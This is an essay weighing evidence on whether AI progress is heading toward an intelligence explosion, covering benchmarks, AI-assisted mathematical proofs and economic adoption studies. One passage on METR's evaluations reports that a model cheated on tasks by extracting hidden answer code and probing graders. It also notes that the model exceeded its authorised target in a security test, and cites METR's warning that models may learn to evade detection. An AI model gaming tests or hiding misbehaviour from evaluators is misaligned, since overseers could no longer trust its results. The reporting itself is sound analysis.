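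Every model so far assumes that a laboratory can tell when its software has improved. In practice, researchers usually choose between two versions of a system by comparing test scores. Suppose they tried 1,000 changes, none of which made any difference, on a test with some random error. The best of the 1,000 would probably score more than three standard errors higher than the original. A fresh test would expose that mistake, but not the more basic one of testing for the wrong thing. An automated laboratory that made such choices thousands of times a day could steadily raise its scores without improving the abilities the tests were meant to measure.

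In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) uses this problem to argue against a rapid explosion. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. His example is SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing faults in real programs. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that its automatic graders accept. For most other work, he argues, even a flawed test is hard to build. AI companies have plenty of writing about how to run a business or negotiate with an armed group, but almost no step-by-step records of people doing these things. He compares training on this writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

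Reed considers several ways round the problem. Models might learn from much less data, but this doesn't help where the relevant data don't exist. A laboratory might simulate the missing experience, but to simulate a market it would have to know what millions of customers want, and some of their preferences emerge only when someone offers them a product. Or it might develop an AI that learns on the job as people do, and release it once it learns fast enough, but Reed argues that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. He concludes that superintelligence is possible, but only through slow and expensive use of AI in the real world.

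Reed's argument is weakest where reliable tests exist. A computer can time a program, check a proof or measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and much AI research consists of improving results on such tests. The loop requires AI to get better at AI research, not at negotiation. The companies can also draw on the outside world, because customers already use their models for many kinds of work and some of that experience can feed into training. Reed's argument therefore supports a limit on the speed of improvement more convincingly than a barrier to it.

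Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their model between the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms and the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate alone, producing an AI that was superhuman at programming and mathematics but unremarkable at much else. That would not be superintelligence under the definition in *From AGI to ASI*. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but add that a narrow system pursuing better scores might discover how to learn quickly from very little experience, which could spread the gains to other fields. On Reed's view, a laboratory might not recognise this discovery if it lacked enough real problems to test it on.

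## Test results, and whether present methods can go all the way

The growth models assume that developers can keep making present systems more capable. Several prominent researchers doubt this, because they think large language models will stop short of general intelligence however much developers spend on them. If they are right, these systems should keep failing at certain tasks, and researchers can test whether that happens.

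### What the critics expect machines to fail at

LeCun objects that a language model has no *world model*, an internal picture of how things behave that lets an agent foresee the results of its actions. Someone with a world model knows, before tipping a full cup, that it will spill. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun argued that machines should learn such a model largely by observing the world, then plan by trying out actions in it. A language model learns mostly from what people have written. His objection would be much weaker if a language model entered an unfamiliar environment, worked out how it behaved and planned accordingly. A machine that learned to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can, would be even stronger evidence against it, because LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world.

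AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than the number of skills it has. By that standard, the famous game-playing programs did badly. Sublime's *The AI Race* (2024) estimates that AlphaGo Zero trained on about 196 million games of Go, which would take a person some 45,000 years to play without a break. AlphaStar beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II but could not play on maps it had not trained on, which even weak human players do easily. Sublime concludes that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, by which he means something closer to superintelligence.

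The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, makes a related claim in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argues that models reason well only in fields that their training covered and where a program can check answers exactly, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. This contrast is probably too sharp, since people also reason better about familiar things. A model that mastered an unfamiliar task in as few attempts as a person needs would be evidence against Chollet's view.

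Marcus's main complaint is that a system that is usually right but fails unpredictably can't be left alone with important work. In remarks quoted by The Week, he points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. LeCun has illustrated a similar worry in his talks with a calculation. If each step of a task has a 1% risk of a fatal error, a model completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. If models completed long tasks with few failures, that would be evidence against both arguments.

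### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizons bear most directly on the question of reliability. The current test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, according to METR (2026). The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each model attempt every task several times, and fits a curve to the results. The estimated chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

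p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work and not how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

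| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures date from January 2026, before a correction that lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. Even allowing for that, the horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6.

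*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This explains why the growth continued despite LeCun's calculation, which treats every error as fatal. A programmer who introduces a bug can run the program, see it fail and fix it, and models have learned to do the same.

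### Fifty per cent is not enough

A horizon of 12 hours means that Opus 4.6 would fail half of its attempts at 12-hour jobs, so an employer couldn't rely on it to do them. The horizon at which it succeeds 80% of the time is a little over one hour, about a tenth as long.

That gap is wider than LeCun's arithmetic implies. If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours. The actual curve is flatter because Opus 4.6 fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones. METR saw the same unevenness in GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures therefore had more to do with the kind of task than with errors that accumulate over time.

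This supports Marcus's complaint that failures are hard to predict. In notes on the method's limits, METR points out that some work isn't worth automating unless the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Taken literally, the fitted curve would put the 98% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about one minute, but nobody has measured this. METR says that measuring even higher reliability would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks.

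But reliability is also improving. The 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend to the 50% horizon, and METR expects the same of higher thresholds. If two horizons both double every 131 days, a tenfold gap between them represents about 14 months of progress. If the trends hold, unreliability delays the use of AI for a given task but doesn't prevent it.

### When models outgrow the test

The horizons of the newest models are much less certain than those of older models. METR gave Opus 4.5 a range from under three hours to just over 12. People had completed and timed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, so the lengths of the others are estimates. Most of the longest estimates are probably too high, because tasks at the top of any noisy ranking tend to be there partly by error.

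The March 2026 correction shows how much the choice of curve affects the results. METR's software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve flatter than the data justified and the strongest models' 50% horizons too high. METR then tried other reasonable choices for Opus 4.6. Leaving out tasks that are publicly available online reduced the model's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning problems at which it excels. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

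In another of these experiments, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was better than its real performance, its estimated horizon fell to nine hours. Failures on short tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, and without them the curve dropped more steeply through the long tasks, where there are few data to constrain it.

By early 2026 the suite was "nearly saturated", according to METR. A test is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Since May, METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

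The following month METR published three very different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. In others it used its trial submissions to find out how the graders would test its work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR considers none of these figures robust, but judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

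OpenAI has since reported that, in a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and the next model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. If the change is real, it would make future scores easier to interpret. But METR had warned in its report on Sol that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour might mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

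### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC tests address Chollet's objection with tasks meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the first version, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most AI methods scored below 20% for five years. Larger models trained only to predict text hardly raised scores. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering.

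Chollet was right that more pretraining would not be enough. But the remedy was to train the same kind of network to reason, so the failure of one training method was poor evidence about the whole approach.

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some of the later progress on its first two tests came from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of them, solve them and train on the correct solutions. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns them.

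The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, without words or instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each completed level is the ratio of the moves a typical successful person needed to the moves the AI took, squared, so an AI that takes ten times as many moves as the person earns 1%. Later levels count for more. The Foundation keeps most of the games private, and designed those to differ from the public ones.

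When the test launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. An average tester would not have finished them all.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and 99.9% with a different *harness*, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses OpenAI's own memory system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit.

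Memory improved Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning turned off, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at full effort. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol was tested in the standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

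OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra appeared. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Foundation answers that a future AGI should manage without such help, and that only a common harness allows a fair ranking of companies. It is right about ranking companies, but the higher score seems more relevant to Chollet's question, because a person playing a game doesn't forget their thoughts after every move. OpenAI's memory system is also general, unlike a harness that researchers had written with particular ARC games in mind, which raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on one game and left it at zero on another.

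The Foundation had expected people to keep using fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games. In OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation now thinks that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

Astra's notes also bear on LeCun's objection. Astra invented a compact notation for the objects in each game, their positions and the rules that governed them, and used it to plan sequences of moves. In a separate trial where it could write and run code, Astra built a world model, in the ordinary sense, of a game it had never seen. It wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

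LeCun can reply that the games are tiny. Each has fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance. The Foundation acknowledges this and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Physical tasks are still much harder for machines. In notes from January 2026, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, although the model could handle programming tasks that took people a couple of hours.

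Chollet's broader idea of efficiency also still holds in part. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves but not the cost of choosing them. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. The score also doesn't account for the vast amount of text Astra trained on. And a high score doesn't rule out that a developer practised on games of the same general kind, as the Foundation suspects happened with the earlier tests.

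### Research mathematics and a combined index

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark tests models on hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, Astra solved 97.6% of a revised set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

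The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. When the answer key is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked wrong. This can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, a model that got 5% overall would have solved fewer than 9% of the rest. More importantly, expert authors and reviewers missed this many errors, and fewer people can check problems as they get harder.

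Individual tests now saturate so quickly that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from different tests, is a better guide to the overall pace. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it, o1 142.3, GPT-5 150 and Astra 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 corresponds to about 13 times as much effective compute. The two models came out 13 months apart, so this is close to the elevenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the past decade. On this measure, progress neither stalled nor sharply accelerated in the year to September 2026.

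The leading companies have released new models since then, but their scores are less useful for judging the critics' objections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, with 59 points, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. In the last full week of November, it also led the general ranking on Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists its Arena score as 1,527 Elo points, compared with 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. A difference of 24 points means voters would prefer the newer model only about 53% of the time.

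Arena measures which answer people like better, so this may not be a plateau in ability. If two models both answer an everyday question well, voters have little reason to prefer either, even if only one could prove a difficult theorem.

### What the scores can't settle

Confident claims that a particular task was out of reach have often been wrong. Unfamiliar games, research-level mathematics problems and day-long programming tasks all seemed far beyond the best models at some point in the past three years. The Foundation's prediction about moves proved wrong within six months of ARC-AGI-3's launch, although its staff had spent years studying this weakness. A critic who points to a current failure therefore needs a reason to think it will last.

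Bostrom's complaint about the recruit who is always new may be such a reason. Astra learned each game during play, but its weights stayed the same, so what it learned lasted only as long as its notes and stored reasoning. Sublime similarly says that an AGI should remember earlier problems and their solutions and not repeat its mistakes. Better memory systems may turn out to be enough. A game that takes a person about 20 minutes can't show whether they are, because the question is whether an AI would be better at a job after six months than on its first day. A test of that would have to last for months and use tasks that build on earlier ones.

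METR's tasks are self-contained by design, and a newcomer can understand each one from the instructions. METR compares the times it records for humans to those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knew the program would be faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically. When METR had reviewers judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, AI performance dropped substantially.

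Models' abilities also remain very uneven across fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including driving and operating a computer by sight. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in programming, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a four-hour horizon in programming would therefore have had a horizon of two to six minutes in visual computer use. Horizons were growing exponentially in the other fields too, and OpenAI says Astra is the best model yet at using computers. But superintelligence requires excellence at virtually everything, so the weakest fields matter most, and they are often the hardest to test.

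Hardly any of these tests could detect a superintelligence, because a model slightly better than the best human and one vastly better would both score 100%. Someone had to know the answer to every FrontierMath problem, and none of METR's tasks would take a skilled person more than 30 hours, whereas *From AGI to ASI* sets the standard for superintelligence at ten years of work by a vast team.

Chess avoids this problem because programs can play each other and earn ratings far above any person's. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof of something no human has proved. Most other fields have no such check. If an AI proposed a way to halve deaths in hospitals, experts would have to try it and count the deaths to find out whether it worked.

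## Observation of AI in research and in the economy

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, and ordinary firms use them too, so people can judge the models by their use in practice as well as by benchmarks. If an intelligence explosion had started, the signs would appear first inside the companies that build AI.

### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis wrote that there had been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion since Good's 1965 paper. He added that experiments in self-improvement had brought modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that human researchers had conceived every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025.

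El Louadi thinks such a long absence should make people more sceptical. But Good's argument concerns machines that can do AI research, and no such machine existed for nearly all of those sixty years, so only the last few years can count as a test of it.

El Louadi's two graphs are weaker evidence than they seem. For the first, he calculated models' errors from the growth of training compute instead of plotting measured errors. The line falls smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration, but his formula converts more compute into a predictable gain, so it would look smooth even if AI had begun to speed up research. The other compares research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but by then the best models scored around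 90% and had few points left to gain.

His main observation, that no explosion had begun by November 2025, still holds without the graphs. Genewein and colleagues likewise write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) gives the same figure, but The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher one.

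The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of research progress. The Next Web reports that as Claude writes more, human review has become Anthropic's new bottleneck. Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the principle behind Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks.

In September Anthropic published an index that measures research more directly. It estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries the work forward under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders can't repeat the ratings without the company's internal records.

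That steep rise implies only a modest gain in speed. Suppose the work that Claude now leads used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now takes none. They could then do about 35% more work (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain may be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervising it takes time. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace, although its engineers had said Claude made them about four times as productive. Both reports can be true if reviews, experiments and decisions use up most of the time saved by faster coding.

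By the same arithmetic, Claude would have to lead half of the research to double the pace. Its share grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months and could reach half fairly soon, so Anthropic's finding is better evidence about 2026 than about 2027. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has sketched three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic considers unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. In the second, where Anthropic places itself, AI makes staff vastly more productive while people keep setting the direction, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full recursive self-improvement.

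OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurement, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. More than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. A system that needs this much help can still be very useful, but a chain of self-improvement can't run faster than the people whose help it needs.

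The technologist Ramez Naam reads the companies' data more sceptically. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he finds that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks has been flat. This is consistent with the growth in Anthropic's index, because a laboratory can hand a lot of routine work to its models without the models getting better at the difficult parts. Scores on the difficult parts matter more for an intelligence explosion, because research will need people until AI can do those parts too.

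### An outside test of AI researchers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, reports one of the few outside checks of agents' ability to do research. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome, so the weakness doesn't seem limited to one company's model.

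Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. Both companies have released stronger models since. Even so, the result fits the companies' own figures. The agents could build and run what a project needed, but they couldn't produce research that experts in the subject would accept. Tadepalli's growth model, in which the length of a task determines whether AI can do it, doesn't account for this difference.

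### The mathematical claims of autumn 2026

Mathematics is better evidence of what the models can do, because outsiders can check a proof without trusting the company that publishes it. In September OpenAI claimed that its agents had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In this version, an outside force acts on the fluid. On 6 October the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model the public can't use. Many include proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.

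On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logical puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* switches and a list of conditions, each of which involves three switches and requires, for example, that the first be on or the second off or the third on. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2^*n* steps. Some methods are faster, but according to the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. This minimum would double each time a certain number of switches was added.

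Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains OpenAI's result. The running time is roughly

2^(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)

with some constants left out. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* can work. But it shrinks extraordinarily slowly. With the constants set to one and logarithms to base two, the exponent doesn't fall to half of *n* until the puzzle has about 10^77 switches. The result would overturn a belief that many theorists held for 25 years, but by itself it wouldn't make any real puzzle easier to solve. Fortnow also notes that it brings nothing new for the travelling salesman and leaves open whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem in NP has a fast method of solution.

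OpenAI says its model found the proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026). Two outside researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, soon posted simpler proofs. Fortnow had not verified the argument but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. A more formal examination was under way in November, organised by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it. All three insist that taking part doesn't mean they certify the proof. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) adds that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass listed another argument against the hypothesis on 25 November.

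According to the same article, both companies also claimed in late November to have separated VP from VNP, which are algebraic relatives of P and NP. Both have released Lean proofs. Such a separation wouldn't settle P versus NP either.

### How far the checks on the Riemann proof go

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked the most thoroughly of all these results. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean checks the steps of a proof but can't confirm that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore had to check both the steps and the statement.

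They used several proof checkers, some written independently of Lean's own. Mint reports that two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that its five main theorems matched the intended statements. On 22 November, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who published a log of the checks, was still repeating some of them, but no check had found an error.

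Human understanding of the proof is much further behind. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found in early December that no journal had published a complete, readable account. Many news reports said a written version would fill 250,000 pages, and The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave that figure on 4 December, but Alpöge has said it was a joke and apologised for it. On the same day, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described the proof as "found and formally verified". The institute expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous, and its president has said it hasn't decided on its $1 million prize for the problem.

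| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force | September | Human checking has produced less confidence than for the Riemann proof |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI warns of possible errors in the rest |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Lean proof and simpler proofs by outsiders; independent examination under way |
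| Riemann hypothesis is true | 20 November | Outside groups certify the Lean proof; no complete readable version in a journal |
| VP differs from VNP | 23 November | Lean proofs from both companies; specialists still have to study them |

The judgement on Navier–Stokes comes from UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report. The rival, purely human proof of the Riemann hypothesis has fared worse. Alessandro Maria Masullo says his manuscript has several problems and is far from ready.

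### What the proofs show about AI research

The Riemann proof is also evidence about how a person and a model divide the work. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement about a simpler number system that behaves much like the whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on a form of differentiation, which is not possible with whole numbers. In a toy problem, Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, and steered the project towards a setting where it might work. Claude then proposed that a sum over the numbers up to X needed a chain of length √X, or about a thousand links for the numbers up to a million.

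Claude then made advances in areas that Alpöge hadn't mastered. He warned that his description of those parts, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He could safely announce a proof he didn't fully understand because Lean had checked it. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says that many mathematicians see the result as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines together make discoveries that neither could make alone. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what Claude could have done without an expert to point it in a promising direction.

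Some mathematicians are less impressed by the proof. In The Week's survey of reactions, Eugenia Cheng compares it to landing a helicopter on Everest, a feat of engineering that has nothing to do with mountaineering. She may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but people who ask what machines can do will care mostly about whether the machine produced a valid proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thinks the result has alarming implications for AI research. In a post that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better. He says people can't have picked this problem because it happened to suit machines, as they might have with earlier successes, since they had named the Riemann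 hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

His argument is strong for the testable parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster, but less convincing for the rest. Lean can check a proof conclusively, usually at little cost, while a new training method may need an expensive experiment, and researchers may still disagree about what the result means. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no trouble with the engineering, which can be checked by running the program, but failed where experts had to judge the research. Companies also choose which successes to announce, and outsiders don't know how many famous problems the same models tried and failed to solve, or how much those attempts cost.

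Impagliazzo told AFP that AI now looks likely to do much or most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further" (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Anthropic's engineers are in much the same position, because they spend more of their time reviewing code that Claude wrote.

### AI as normal technology

Even if AI can do all this, its effects on the wider economy might not be dramatic, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explained in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society.

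They distinguish three steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces better methods, such as a more capable model. Application turns a method into a product that does a particular job, and diffusion is the spread of that product through firms and institutions. Each step has its own limits on speed. A laboratory may release a new model every few months, but a company that wants to use it may have to change its software, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. That decision can take years, however good the model is.

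Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This happened about forty years after the first power stations opened.

AI is adopted even more slowly where errors can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a program that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed about two thirds of cases. Such failures give hospitals good reason to test each new system themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying a tool from depending on it. In 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours, according to a survey.

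Genewein and colleagues accept that AGI may turn out to be a normal technology, with an impact no larger than that of the internet or smartphones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept for predicting what AI will do, and they favour policies that make society resilient to AI's failures.

### Testing the idea on firms and programmers

Programming should be among the easiest cases for rapid diffusion, since AI is good at it and programmers like new tools. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, Hao He and colleagues compared software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that didn't. The adopters worked much faster at first, but the gain faded. Their code also became more complex and set off more warnings in automatic quality checks, and these effects lasted. The researchers found that the decline in quality was a major reason for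 the later slowdown. The tools they studied are now old, and better models may write cleaner code or fix problems in code that earlier ones wrote.

A later study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding increase. The gain shrank at each step from coding to release to download, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Part of the reason may be that people don't have more time to try new software just because more is released, so downloads of even excellent new programs would partly replace downloads of others.

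Large companies report a similar pattern. In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and the second doesn't measure the size of the effect, so firms that already benefited could have benefited much more without changing it. Still, it suggests that few companies began to see an effect on profit in a year when the models improved a great deal.

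The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years to reach 50%, though it may take less time because adoption often speeds up midway. In this survey, a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt itself around AI.

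Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude use varied widely between countries. Its usage index compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population in the countries covered. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the population, and Nigeria's was only 0.2 times, a 23-fold difference in use per person. Use rose with national income, as it did with earlier technologies. Anthropic's *Economic Research* adds that early users in poorer countries tend to be students or technical people with specific, valuable tasks, while casual and personal use grows as a market matures. Claude succeeds at most tasks users give it, but less often at tasks that would take a person longer. This agrees with METR's tests, though here too the company is measuring its own product.

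All these figures fit the normal-technology view. Many could also be explained by AI being less useful than its makers claim. The Riemann proof and the long programming tasks are evidence against that explanation, at least for work where a computer can check the result.

### Why slow diffusion leaves the laboratories' pace open

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between the steps also limits what their evidence can show, because if invention can run far ahead of diffusion, slow diffusion is weak evidence about the pace of invention. A survey of firms covers models that customers could buy and had time to adopt. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from an unreleased model. A large advance inside a laboratory might take years to appear in the profit figures McKinsey reports.

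Recursive self-improvement also needs very little diffusion, because AI has to spread only through the few companies that build it. It has spread fast there. At Anthropic, Claude's share of new code rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in little over a year. The Next Web puts Claude Code's share of all public changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, at 4.5%. The two figures measure different things, and the second leaves out other AI tools, but measurement alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Anthropic doesn't face most of the obstacles that delay a hospital or a bank. Its staff know the model's weaknesses and can change their own procedures without asking a regulator, and much of their work is code that a computer can test.

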